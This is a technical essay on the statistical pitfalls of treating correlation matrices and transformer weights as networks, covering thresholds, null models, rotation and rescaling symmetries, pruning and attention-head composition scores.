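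A regular grid of sensors should have long paths, since a route across it must go from neighbour to neighbour. In simulations of square grids, Bialonski and colleagues counted a network as a small world if it had more than twice the clustering of a random graph and less than twice the path length. Many grids qualified unaltered, and replacing fewer than 2% of the links with random ones was enough to make the sparser grids qualify too. In small networks, one to five false links could be enough. Path length is therefore a fragile measure wherever a threshold lets through even a few accidental edges.

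Duplicate nodes are another source of clustering. Suppose two sensors record the same source, so that they correlate strongly with each other and share all their neighbours. If this happens to every node in a network, a node that had k neighbours and a clustering of C will have a clustering of

$$C^* = \frac{3}{2k+1} + \frac{2C(k-1)}{2k+1}$$

Duplicating every node and linking each copy to its original would raise the clustering coefficient of a node with four neighbours and no triangles from 0 to one third. The average path length hardly changes. Random networks met the criteria for a small world after their nodes were duplicated in this way. Two units in a transformer that respond to the same feature of the text would have the same effect on a graph of correlations.

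### Where to put the threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as an edge for every correlation above 0.5. Its main weakness, described by Simpson, Bowman and Laurienti (2013) in *Analyzing complex functional brain networks*, is that the number of edges varies from network to network. A comparison of two networks may therefore reflect only a difference in density. Density may also depend on the amount of data. For independent signals, Bialonski and colleagues give it as approximately 2Φ(−θ√T), where θ is the threshold and T the length of the series. A threshold of 0.1 would thus give a density of 2.5% with 500 time points and 32% with 100.

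Researchers can avoid this by fixing the density, for example by keeping the strongest 10% of pairs. Fixing the average degree is equivalent when the networks have the same number of nodes. But if one person's brain signals are only weakly correlated, the rule adds weak and possibly accidental edges to that person's network, while it drops strong edges from someone else's. It also erases real differences in overall connection strength, which Masuda and colleagues note is often a good predictor of disease. A fixed density also produces a network even when the data are only noise.

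A significance test is meant to keep only correlations that are unlikely to be accidental, but testing every pair can still let through many false edges. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about 25,000 of them would pass by chance. The standard correction for so many tests requires a p-value below about one in ten million, which removes many real links. A milder procedure limits the expected share of false edges among those that pass and allows for dependence between the tests.

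With a lot of data, the problem reverses. If a million tokens counted as independent observations, a correlation of 0.006 would pass even the strict test. Nearly every pair of units in a language model might then have a significant edge, making the graph too dense to be useful. A significant correlation is probably not zero, but it may still be too small to matter.

The threshold can also be based on the shape of the network. In *A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis*, Zamani Esfahlani and Sayama (2017) start with the highest possible threshold and lower it until the largest connected part of the graph is as large as it was before the cut, which is usually when every node has joined. They compared the method with 11 other settings on simulated brain images and on scans of children and of people with schizophrenia, checking how much each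 threshold changed measures such as path length and modularity. Methods that used the network's shape mostly changed these measures less than fixed percentages did.

The weakness of the percolation method is that the most isolated node sets the threshold for the whole network. In the illustration with 1,000 nodes, a node whose effect is 2 standard deviations below average has an expected 0.3 edges at a threshold of 2. The method would have to keep lowering the threshold until the last such node had an edge, adding thousands of other edges in the process. A researcher also cannot present the network's connectedness as a finding, because the method guarantees it.

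At the other extreme, a maximum spanning tree is built by adding the strongest pairs one at a time, skipping any edge that would close a loop, until all the nodes are connected. It has one fewer edge than nodes and no triangles, so its clustering is zero whatever the data.

No single threshold is clearly right, so many researchers repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds. Masuda and colleagues describe a study of children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder that used thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. The brain networks of both the patients and the healthy children were small worlds, but the patients' were somewhat less so. For one measure, the difference was statistically significant over part of the range. Persistent homology does this more systematically, by recording the thresholds at which each separate part or loop of the network appears and vanishes.

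A threshold sweep protects against a result that depends on one lucky choice, but the hubs in the table above are an artefact present at every threshold, so a sweep would make them look robust. The node with an effect of 2 has far more edges than the average node at thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations.

The alternative to thresholding is to keep all the weights. This preserves the most information, but Simpson and colleagues warn that the computations become too heavy for large networks. They add that results from a fully connected network are not comparable with those from a sparse one, where information has to travel through the links between clusters. Most network measures also require positive weights, so researchers usually take the absolute value of negative correlations or remove those edges. Indirect correlations stay in the graph, along with many small values that are mostly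 noise.

Hubs also mean something different in a correlation network. Masuda and colleagues show that a node's correlations with all the nodes, including itself, add up to the covariance between its signal and the sum of all the signals (each scaled to a variance of 1). The strongest hub, which has the largest total, is therefore the node that most closely follows the overall trend. It might coordinate the other nodes, or it might just respond to the same thing they do.

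Partial correlation addresses indirect links by measuring how much two signals still correlate after subtracting what the other nodes can predict about each. Its estimates are noisier than those of ordinary correlation. With 100 nodes and 200 observations, the sampling error is about 1.4 times as large, and with fewer observations than nodes the standard formula doesn't work.

### What to randomise

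Edge swapping, the usual null model, is too weak a test for a graph of correlations. Swapped edges do not have to obey the triangle bound, so the random graphs have little clustering, and nearly any correlation network will look highly clustered by comparison. The network of sensor distances passed this test, with 4.97 times the clustering of its degree-preserving random graphs.

A better null model starts from random data and puts them through the same steps as the real data, including the same threshold. The resulting graphs contain whatever triangles and hubs the method produces by itself. The analyst must still decide which properties of the real data the random data should preserve.

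The simplest choice is to shuffle the values of each signal independently. This removes all links between signals, but it also makes smooth signals jagged and so removes the extra clustering that smoothness causes. Phase randomisation avoids this by treating each signal as a sum of waves and shifting each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. Each signal stays as smooth as it was, but its peaks no longer line up with those of the others. The random time shifts in the brain-scan study of information flow serve the same purpose.

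If only the correlation table is available, one can generate random tables that resemble it. The algorithm of Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer draws random signals and computes their covariances, matching the average and spread of the original correlations. Because the random tables are computed from signals, they obey the triangle bound. All their nodes have the same expected strength, which makes them the counterpart of a plain random graph.

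Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018) later introduced a counterpart of the degree-preserving null in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*. They look for the most random distribution of signals that preserves each node's original strength in expectation. This is a normal distribution whose parameters can be fitted iteratively. They then draw as many observations from it as the real data had and compute a new correlation matrix from them.

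They applied it to five data sets: a questionnaire on motivation, brain scans of two people, and share prices in Japan and the United States. By a standard weighted measure, all five had significantly more clustering than independent noise but significantly less than the new null. The unequal strengths of the nodes alone would therefore have produced more clustering than the data contained. A second measure, which discounts indirect correlations, gave higher values than the null in all five cases, although the difference was not significant for the Japanese shares. Whether these data count as clustered therefore depends on both the null and the measure.

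The same paper also tests a search for modules on tables that had unequal node strengths but, by construction, no modules. With the Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer algorithm as the null, the search returned significant modules in all five cases. Using a null without hubs can therefore make hubs look like modules.

Random matrix theory offers a way to separate noise from signal without generating random tables. It predicts the range of the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation each independent pattern in the data accounts for. For N independent signals with L observations each, the largest should be about

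$$\lambda_+ = \left(1+\sqrt{N/L}\right)^2$$

With 100 signals and 500 observations this is 2.1, and patterns with a smaller eigenvalue could be noise. The largest eigenvalue often represents a trend that all the signals share, which researchers can also remove. Masuda and colleagues describe a study of the biological clock in mice in which neither a global threshold nor ordinary module detection found groups of neurons. After the researchers filtered out the noise and the common trend, two groups with opposite activity appeared.

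Kojaku and Masuda use the null model to choose the edges. They subtract the correlations it predicts from the measured ones and draw an edge only where a clear difference remains, with a penalty for each additional edge. Their method can also compare several null models and pick the one that describes the data best, which for three economic data sets was often the one that preserves node strength. The method is slow. A network of 1,930 nodes took about three hours on 16 threads, and because the time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, one twice as large would take about a day.

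### Are thresholds ever justified?

Setting small correlations to zero can bring the table closer to the truth, because most of them are noise in a limited sample. Masuda and colleagues cite simulations in which several kinds of threshold estimated the true covariances better than the raw data did. But the true table in these simulations was sparse, so most of the values that the threshold removed had a true value of zero. The methods also kept the weights of the surviving pairs instead of turning them all into 1s. Neither condition holds in a study that reduces a dense table to unweighted edges and then reports how sparse the network is.

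Defenders can also point out that hubs are not always an artefact. In some real data sets, node strengths are quite unequal even before thresholding, although their distribution has a thinner tail than the degree distributions of typical networks.

The illustration with 1,000 nodes shows that thresholding can make a node look like a much more extreme hub than it is. Before the cut, a node with an effect of 3 has a total about 3 standard deviations above the mean, roughly what one would expect of the highest of 1,000 ordinary values. After a cut at 2, it has about 280 edges, 7.5 standard deviations above the mean degree. The node ranks at or near the top either way, so the threshold keeps the order of the nodes about right but greatly exaggerates the distance between them. The thresholded graph could therefore support the claim that this node has the strongest connections, but not the claim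 that the network has a few nodes unlike all the others.

Even the order is reliable only if a node's values rise and fall together, as they do in this model. In the five-node graph from the introduction, the threshold removed the hub because all its edges were weak.

A handful of densely interlinked hubs is therefore weak evidence of a connective core in a thresholded graph, because thresholding random numbers can produce both the hubs and the links between them. The model of Cantwell and colleagues does not produce modules, so connector hubs would be harder to dismiss, provided that the modules themselves stand out against random data thresholded in the same way.

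## Neuron-to-neuron weights: why degree says nothing in dense layers

An ordinary transformer has almost no weights that are exactly zero, so its weight graph contains nearly every edge that the architecture permits, and most standard measures depend only on the sizes of the layers. In the pigeon table, by contrast, 87% of the cells hold a 0. In other respects, trained weights look like the closest thing a transformer has to the pigeon's wiring diagram, because each weight links two specific parts, stays the same whatever text the model reads, and doesn't have to be estimated from noisy recordings.

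### One MLP block of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 numbers at each token position, and each of its 12 MLP blocks has 3,072 hidden neurons. One block can be represented as a graph with three layers of nodes: the 768 residual coordinates that the block reads, the 3,072 neurons, and the 768 coordinates that it writes to. With each weight as an edge, the graph has 4,608 nodes and 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 edges.

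Every neuron has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, so its degree is 1,536. Every residual coordinate has a degree of 3,072. The residual coordinates are therefore the hubs by degree, but only because the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. Betweenness reverses the ranking. Each of the 589,824 pairs of input and output coordinates is connected by 3,072 equally short paths, one through each neuron, which gives every neuron a betweenness of 192. Every residual coordinate has a betweenness of 0.

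The clustering is zero because a triangle would need an edge within a layer or one that skips a layer, and the block has neither. Adding an edge from each input coordinate to the same output coordinate, to represent the residual stream carrying its old value past the block, would give every neuron a clustering of 1/1,535. Training changes the weights but hardly ever makes one exactly zero, so an untrained copy of the block has the same degrees, betweenness and clustering as the trained one.

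The usual null model, edge swapping, does not help either, because it needs unconnected pairs of neurons to move edges to, and a full layer has none. A program that ignores the layers could still swap an edge into a neuron with an edge out of one, but this would create impossible edges, such as one between two neurons of the same block, and those edges would form triangles. GPT-2 would then seem to have remarkably little clustering compared with these random graphs, only because it has layers.

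### Strength and magnitude cuts

Since all the edges exist, the obvious remedy is to use their weights. An analyst can compare the neurons' strengths, or drop every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold and count the remaining edges.

Both approaches give a higher degree to neurons whose weights are large overall. Suppose each neuron's 768 input weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation, here called the neuron's scale, that varies between neurons. This table gives the expected number of inputs left after a cut, with both the scale and the cut in units of an ordinary neuron's standard deviation.

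| Scale of the neuron's weights | Relative strength | Inputs left after a cut at 2 | Inputs left after a cut at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 140 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 244 | 103 |

A neuron whose weights have twice the usual scale has twice the usual strength, but it keeps seven times as many inputs after the lower cut and about fifty times as many after the higher one. Its weights are otherwise random, so it has no special pattern of connections. As with the node effects in thresholded random data, the cut turns a modest difference in scale into a much larger difference in degree.

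Strength at least keeps the difference modest, but a strong neuron is not necessarily important. Researchers who prune models (delete parts to save memory) have tested this. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) scores each GPT-2 neuron by the length of its vector of input weights, a form of strength, and removes the lowest-scoring neurons. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) compares a magnitude rule for groups of GPT-2's MLP neurons with random removal. The measure of damage is perplexity, roughly the number of tokens among which the model's prediction is split at each step, so lower is better.

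Removing the 5% of groups with the lowest magnitude raised perplexity by 18.9%, compared with an average of 11.9% for a random 5%, with a spread of 3.7 points. Removing the lowest-magnitude groups also raised perplexity more than random removal at 3% and 8%, though by margins closer to the spread. So the low-magnitude groups were no safer to remove than the others, and perhaps less safe. A search guided by measured damage found a different 5% of groups whose removal lowered perplexity by 4.5%.

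### Rotating the residual stream

Both remedies have a deeper problem because the same model can have many different weight graphs. Elhage and colleagues remark that one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves an exact form of this for transformers that use RMSNorm, a step before each block that divides the stream by its length.

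Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. One applies Q to the token vectors and to everything the blocks write into the stream. One then applies the reverse transformation to the weights that read from the stream, including those of the final step that scores the next token. RMSNorm does not interfere, because a rotated vector has the same length as before. For a neuron with input weights w and a stream vector x,

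$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^\top x) = w \cdot x$$

so the neuron receives exactly the same input as before.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and holds (3, 1), and a neuron has input weights (1, 0). The neuron receives 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71) and the stream to (1.41, 2.83), and the neuron still receives 3. But thresholding the weights at 0.5 gives one edge before the rotation and two after it, while thresholding at 0.8 gives one edge before and none after.

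The effect is greater in a real model. In a stream of 768 coordinates, a rotation can spread a single weight of 1 over all of them, at 0.036 each. The sum of the absolute weights then rises from 1 to almost 28, although the neuron does exactly what it did before. The length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) stays at 1, so it is a better measure of a neuron's strength than the sum of the absolute weights.

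RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, which would single out the original axes, so one has to multiply these scales into the weights that follow before rotating the model. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the weights of the preceding block, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model that one can rotate freely.

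Engineers rotate models in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates them so that they can run with 4-bit numbers. Ashkboos and colleagues align the axes with the directions in which the residual stream varies most, then delete the least important axes. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. A residual coordinate that looks like a hub in one copy of a model may therefore have no counterpart in a rotated copy that gives the same answers.

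Leaving the residual coordinates out of the graph and linking neurons directly through virtual weights avoids the problem. Each virtual weight is the dot product of one neuron's output vector and another's input vector, so no rotation changes it. But this graph is as dense as the other. In GPT-2 Small, each of the 36,864 MLP neurons would have an edge to all 33,792 neurons in the other layers. The graph does have triangles, because edges can skip layers. But any two neighbours of a neuron share an edge unless they are in the same layer, so every neuron has a clustering coefficient of 0.91, whether or not the model has been trained.

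### Rescaling a neuron

Many newer models, such as the Llama family, use a gated MLP, in which each hidden neuron has three sets of weights. The output of the block is

$$y = \sum_j \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\,d_j$$

Here x is the normalised stream, and g, u and d are the neuron's gate, up-projection and down-projection weights. SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive values through and mostly blocks negative ones. The up-projection enters only through a multiplication, so multiplying u by ten and dividing d by ten leaves the output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule, with a different factor allowed for every neuron.

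Suppose a neuron has 1,000 up-projection weights and 1,000 down-projection weights, all of size 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it has no edges. After the change, its up-projection weights are 1 and its down-projection weights are 0.01, so it has 1,000 inputs and no outputs. The opposite change gives it 1,000 outputs and no inputs. An analyst could describe the same neuron as isolated, a collector of information or a broadcaster.

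Strength is not safe either. If the up-projection weights add up to U and the down-projection weights to D in absolute value, a factor of c gives a total of

$$cU + \frac{D}{c}$$

This has a minimum of 2√(UD) but no maximum. In the example it rises from 200 to 1,010. Because each neuron has its own factor, rescaling can put the neurons of a gated MLP in any order of strength without changing any output.

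Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves the corresponding result for gradients, which measure how much a model's error changes when a weight is adjusted slightly. Researchers often rank parts of a model by gradient size, but Kim shows that such rescalings can produce any ranking. Kim also tests the practical effect on attention heads, where scale can similarly be shifted between two of a head's weight matrices. Two rescaled versions of an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative made identical predictions. Kim then removed from each version the 22 heads ranked lowest by gradient size. The two lists of removed heads differed in four heads, and one pruned model was right 95% of the time while the other was right 51% of the time, about chance.

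Not every weight can be rescaled this way. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate cannot, because doubling the input of SiLU does not exactly double its output. In an MLP that uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the input and output weights can be rescaled. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function, and has no gate, so its MLP neurons have no exact rescaling symmetry. For GPT-2, the argument against thresholding single weights therefore depends on the rotation.

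A hub that disappears when the same function is written with different weights reflects how the model stores its weights, whereas Shanahan's hypothesis is about how information can travel. This is true even if the hub arose naturally in training. A defender of weight graphs could object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that nobody would multiply a neuron's weights by ten. The natural imbalance was indeed small in the eight public models that Kim examined, where evening out the paired matrices took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. But engineers also rescale weights to make models easier to compress, and a downloaded model may have been rescaled this way.

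Some weight graphs do pass this test. Kim's remedies include balancing, which rescales each pair of factors to equal size before measuring anything. Balancing every neuron of a gated MLP before computing the virtual weights between neurons makes the up- and down-projection edges independent of both symmetries. Balancing is still a convention, though, because giving every up-projection vector a length of 1 would also produce a unique graph, but with different hubs.

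### Does the cut graph still compute anything?

Dropping weak edges from a weight graph amounts to setting small weights to zero. Engineers call this magnitude pruning and have measured its effect on language models. If the remaining edges included the connections the model needs, the model should still work with only those weights.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the perplexity of several models after magnitude pruning without retraining, including OPT-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small.

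| Model | All weights | Half removed | 60% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 | 200 | 938 | 3,855 | 6,513 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.5 | 16 | 1,920 | about 50,000 | about 48,000 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.9 | 6.8 | 12 | 218 | about 74,000 |

LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 48,000 is worse than guessing at random. A graph as sparse as the pigeon's would keep 13% of the weights, far fewer than these models need to work. Thresholding would therefore create the sparsity that makes a weight graph look like a brain network.

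The figures also depend on the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied one threshold to all the linear weights of a model, as a network analyst would with a fixed cut. Gemma 3 1B's perplexity rose from 64 to 333 with 30% of its weights removed, and to over a million with half removed. The problem also affects much larger models. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B has a perplexity of 40 after losing half its weights and over 11,000 after losing 65%.

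Small weights matter together even if no single one does. Not every weak edge is necessarily important, because the damage from removing them could come from a small share of them, or from errors that build up from layer to layer. A graph can also be useful without being a working model, but path lengths, betweenness and rich clubs all assume that signals travel along the edges in the graph. In a transformer cut to 10% of its weights, much of the signal that mattered travelled along the removed edges.

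The damage is also uneven in a way that bears on a connective core. Borobia and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into features, on the original and the pruned models, and counted how many of the original features had a close match afterwards. In Gemma 3 with 30% of its weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The frequent features are probably the more general ones, so a magnitude cut may do most harm to the very features that serve many purposes. (A feature's survival did not predict how much it affected the model's output, so this is only a hint.)

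Wanda, a pruning method, can choose edges better than a plain cut by weight size. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the signal that reaches it. With half of the weights removed, LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 6.9 with Wanda and 16 with the plain cut, and Llama 3.1 405B has 2.75 and 40. But in Borobia and colleagues' tests, the plain cut did less damage to Gemma 3 when up to 40% of the weights were removed.

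Another advantage of Wanda for graphs is that rescaling a neuron in a gated MLP doesn't change which edges it keeps. Wanda ranks each weight only against others that feed the same node, and rescaling multiplies all of the neuron's up-projection scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Its down-projection scores don't change, because the weights shrink by the same factor as the neuron's signal grows. A rotation would still change which edges are kept. The drawback of ranking within each node is that every node in a layer keeps the same share of its inputs, so in-degree is constant and only out-degree could reveal a hub.

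Much sparser models can work if they are retrained. Randrianantenaina and colleagues remove weights in stages and adjust some of the remaining ones after each stage. LLaMA-2-7B then has a perplexity of 21 with 90% of its weights removed and 46 with 99% removed. The edges in a graph of such a model affect its output, but the graph describes the adjusted model, in which functions may have moved to different parts of the network to compensate for the removed weights.

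Using a single ranking for the whole model can also make a neuron look like a hub only because of its layer. In their results for OPT-125M with 90% of the weights removed, the share that remained ranged from 2% in one matrix to 34% in the input weights of the first MLP block. A neuron in that block would have about 260 inputs on average, compared with 77 if every matrix had been cut equally.

### Four controls

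Even a cut that preserves the function would need a comparison to show that its hubs mean anything. Each of the following controls goes through the same steps as the trained model, with a cut that keeps the same share of edges in each matrix. (A fixed cut would not be fair, since training can change the overall size of the weights.)

| Control | What it keeps | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
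| Untrained copy | The architecture and the initial distribution of weights | Whether training produced the feature |
| Weights shuffled within each matrix | The layers and every weight value | Whether it matters where the weights are |
| Input weights shuffled within each neuron | Each neuron's input strength as well | Whether it matters which inputs are strong |
| Rotated or rescaled copy | Everything the model computes | Whether the feature depends on arbitrary coordinates |

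In an untrained copy of GPT-2's MLP block, keeping 10% of the input weights would leave each neuron with about 77 inputs, give or take 8. Shuffling the trained weights within the matrix gives almost the same distribution, even if a few weights are huge. A neuron with 200 inputs in the trained model would be about 15 standard deviations above the average for either the untrained or the shuffled weights.

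That would show that training had made the neuron unusual, but not that it had a special place in the network. If weights are normally distributed, a neuron needs weights only 46% larger than average to keep 200 inputs. Shuffling the weights within each neuron would still leave this one with 200 inputs, so the count doesn't depend on which inputs have the large weights. The pattern of connections could differ from this shuffled control, for example if many neurons share the same strong inputs.

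A feature should differ between the trained model and each of the first three controls, but it should stay the same in rotated and rescaled copies. Kim recommends checking that the outputs of the two copies match before comparing the measurements.

### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) reports a parameter graph with modules, a few highly connected neurons and a visible core. BDH, its language model, has a new design rather than that of a standard transformer, with many neurons and a narrow channel between them. An encoder matrix E compresses the neurons' activity into 256 numbers, and a decoder matrix D expands these into signals to the same neurons. The product DE holds a value for each ordered pair of neurons, much like a virtual weight, so rotating the channel does not affect the graph. The layers share their parameters, so the graph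 can have loops.

The model in the experiment had 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons, divided among four heads. For one head, the table has 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million values. Most of these look like noise from passing so many links through a narrow channel, but the distribution has a long tail of large positive values. Kosowski and colleagues put the cut at 1.2, where this tail begins to dominate, and kept 46,820 edges. The resulting graph has a density of 0.07% and an average of 5.7 outgoing edges per neuron.

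The evidence for modules is good. The researchers compared the graph's modularity with that of random graphs and of random matrix products with the same narrow channel. The matrix products come close to the untrained-copy control. As the researchers lowered the threshold to add edges, the modularity of the random versions quickly fell to zero. The trained graph's modularity stayed almost constant up to more than a million edges, which neither a lucky threshold nor the narrow channel can explain.

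The case for hubs is weaker. Kosowski and colleagues found that the number of edges per neuron roughly follows a power law, but they report no null model. A neuron with an unusually long encoder or decoder vector will have larger values throughout its column or row, and a high threshold turns such differences into a long tail of degrees. Random matrices whose vectors are all about equally long would not reproduce that tail, so the right null model would keep the length of each neuron's vectors and randomise only their directions.

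The evidence for a core and a periphery is a drawing of the graph, which the paper describes as "hinting at" such a structure. Any network with a few hubs tends to look like this because the hubs end up in the middle of the drawing. Comparing the graph's rich-club coefficient with those of degree-preserving random graphs would be a proper test.

These results all describe one part of one model, which the researchers chose as representative. They trained five models, and in each, 12 of the 16 such tables had the expected distribution of values. One head in each model had no long positive tail and seemed to work by inhibition. So there is decent evidence that training gives this architecture a modular graph, but not yet that it has a connective core. This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to transformers with ordinary MLPs.

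### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

A more direct solution is to train a model with few connections from the start. In 2018, Mocanu and colleagues started small networks with a sparse, random set of connections and repeatedly replaced the weakest with new ones during training. The initially random layers developed a few highly connected neurons. Because many possible connections were absent from these networks, a neuron's degree could reflect something other than layer width.

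Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a similar method at OpenAI on transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually during the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with only about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. The model had to learn to work with the remaining weights, so this method, unlike thresholding after training, removes nothing that the finished model uses.

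In their graphs, the nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual coordinate. An edge is a nonzero weight. This definition solves both symmetry problems. Rescaling a neuron cannot create or remove an edge, because a zero weight stays zero. A rotation would destroy the sparsity by turning most of the zeros into small nonzero numbers, so the original coordinates have a special status that they lack in a dense model. The researchers also chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would have a special meaning in the residual stream.

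The edges also seem to be meaningful. To find the part of a model that performs a given task, Gao and colleagues froze as many nodes as possible at their average values without letting performance fall below a set level. Across 20 simple tasks, the remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with similar overall performance. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing only a task's circuit severely impairs the model's performance on that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in a dense model.

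Gao and colleagues counted edges to measure how easy a circuit is to understand, not to find hubs, but their counts suggest that degrees vary. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, or about 10 each. Six channels that track how deeply lists are nested have 283, or about 47 each. The two circuits come from different models, so this is only an indication. Degree cannot show this kind of difference in GPT-2 because its layers are dense.

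An analyst looking for a connective core in these models would still have to account for the training method. Every matrix has the same share of nonzero weights, so no layer can become denser than the others. The method is also designed to leave each neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, a density of 1 in 1,000 leaves only about two per neuron on average, so this rule could shape much of the degree distribution. A single MLP block still has no triangles, but edges can now be swapped within each matrix because it has empty positions to move them to.

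The sparsity itself could also produce a core. A model that may keep only one weight in a thousand must use few connections, much as Shanahan supposes early brains did, and might route information through a few shared nodes for that reason alone. Finding such nodes would support the idea that scarce wiring favours a core, but it would be weaker evidence about dense models, where there is little pressure to limit connections.

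Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and they do not expect to train a leading model to be sparse. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at every layer. In an early test, they changed one node in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. Translating that change into the dense model made it much more likely to close the string with the other mark. If this works on a larger scale, researchers could look for a hub in the sparse graph and then test whether the corresponding activity has a wide influence in the dense model.

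## Attention heads linked by their weights and by their activity

Attention heads make a much smaller graph than neurons do. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and researchers have worked out what several dozen of them do. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues use their weight graph and their activity graph to look for communities of heads and to compare wiring with activity. They do not test for a connective core, and they mention "hub heads" only once, when describing a picture of the weight graph. A test for a core in these graphs would have to control for the size of each head's weights and the order of the layers, because both can produce hubs.

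### Three ways for one head to feed another

A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to. The current position produces a query, each position up to that point produces a key, and the head attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The value matrix determines what the head copies from those positions, and the output matrix determines how it writes the result into the residual stream.

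An earlier head, A, can therefore influence a later head, B, in three ways. In query composition, A's output contributes to B's queries, and in key composition, it contributes to B's keys. Both can change which positions B attends to. In value composition, A's output becomes part of what B copies.

Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of key composition in small models. One head marks each position with the token that came before it. A later head, called an induction head, attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. After one mention of "Ada Lovelace", the model can then predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

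Li and colleagues measure the three links as

$$SC_Q = \lVert W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B\rVert_F,\qquad SC_K = \lVert W_{OV}^A (W_{QK}^B)^\top\rVert_F,\qquad SC_V = \lVert W_{OV}^A W_{OV}^B\rVert_F$$

and add them up to get the weight of the edge from A to B. Here W_OV is the product of a head's value and output matrices, and W_QK is the product of its query and key matrices. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

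These edges avoid the problems with rotation and rescaling that affect graphs of single weights. Rotating the residual stream turns each product M into QᵀMQ, which has the same sum of squared entries. Doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights also leaves the edges unchanged, because W_OV stays the same.

An edge's weight grows with the size of both heads' matrices, so a large head can get a heavier edge than a small head that is better aligned. In the simplest case, head A writes along a single direction and head B reads its queries along a single direction. The weight of the query edge is then the size of A's matrix times the size of B's matrix times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If B's matrix has size 1, the edge has weight 2 when A's matrix has size 10 and the cosine is 0.2, but weight 0.9 when A's matrix has size 1 and the cosine is 0.9.

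This is partly reasonable, because a head that writes longer vectors does change the stream more, but a head can also have the greatest strength in the graph just because its own weights are large. Summing the three links adds a more arbitrary element. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the stream before each block reads it and again before the final step, so doubling everything the model writes into the stream would leave its predictions practically unchanged. But it would double every query and key edge and quadruple every value edge, since the value measure includes the output weights of both heads, and this could change the ranking of heads by total strength.

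### Removing the size of the heads

Elhage and colleagues had already used a normalised version, known as the composition score. For query composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^A\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{QK}^B\rVert_F}$$

with the transpose of W_QK for key composition and W_OV in its place for value composition. From this they subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In a stream with d dimensions, that average is about 1/√d, or 0.036 for GPT-2 Small. In the example above, the two heads would score 0.2 and 0.9 before the subtraction, so the better-aligned head would now come first.

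Normalising does not completely remove the influence of size. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) computed the scores for all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 Small. For value composition, the score tended to fall as the product of the two norms rose, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Large heads may therefore look poorly connected on the normalised score, although they look well connected on the raw one. The normalised score also depends mostly on the few directions in which a head's matrices are strongest.

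The composition score is also noisy in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Splitting each head's matrix into separate components and scoring those individually made the links much clearer.

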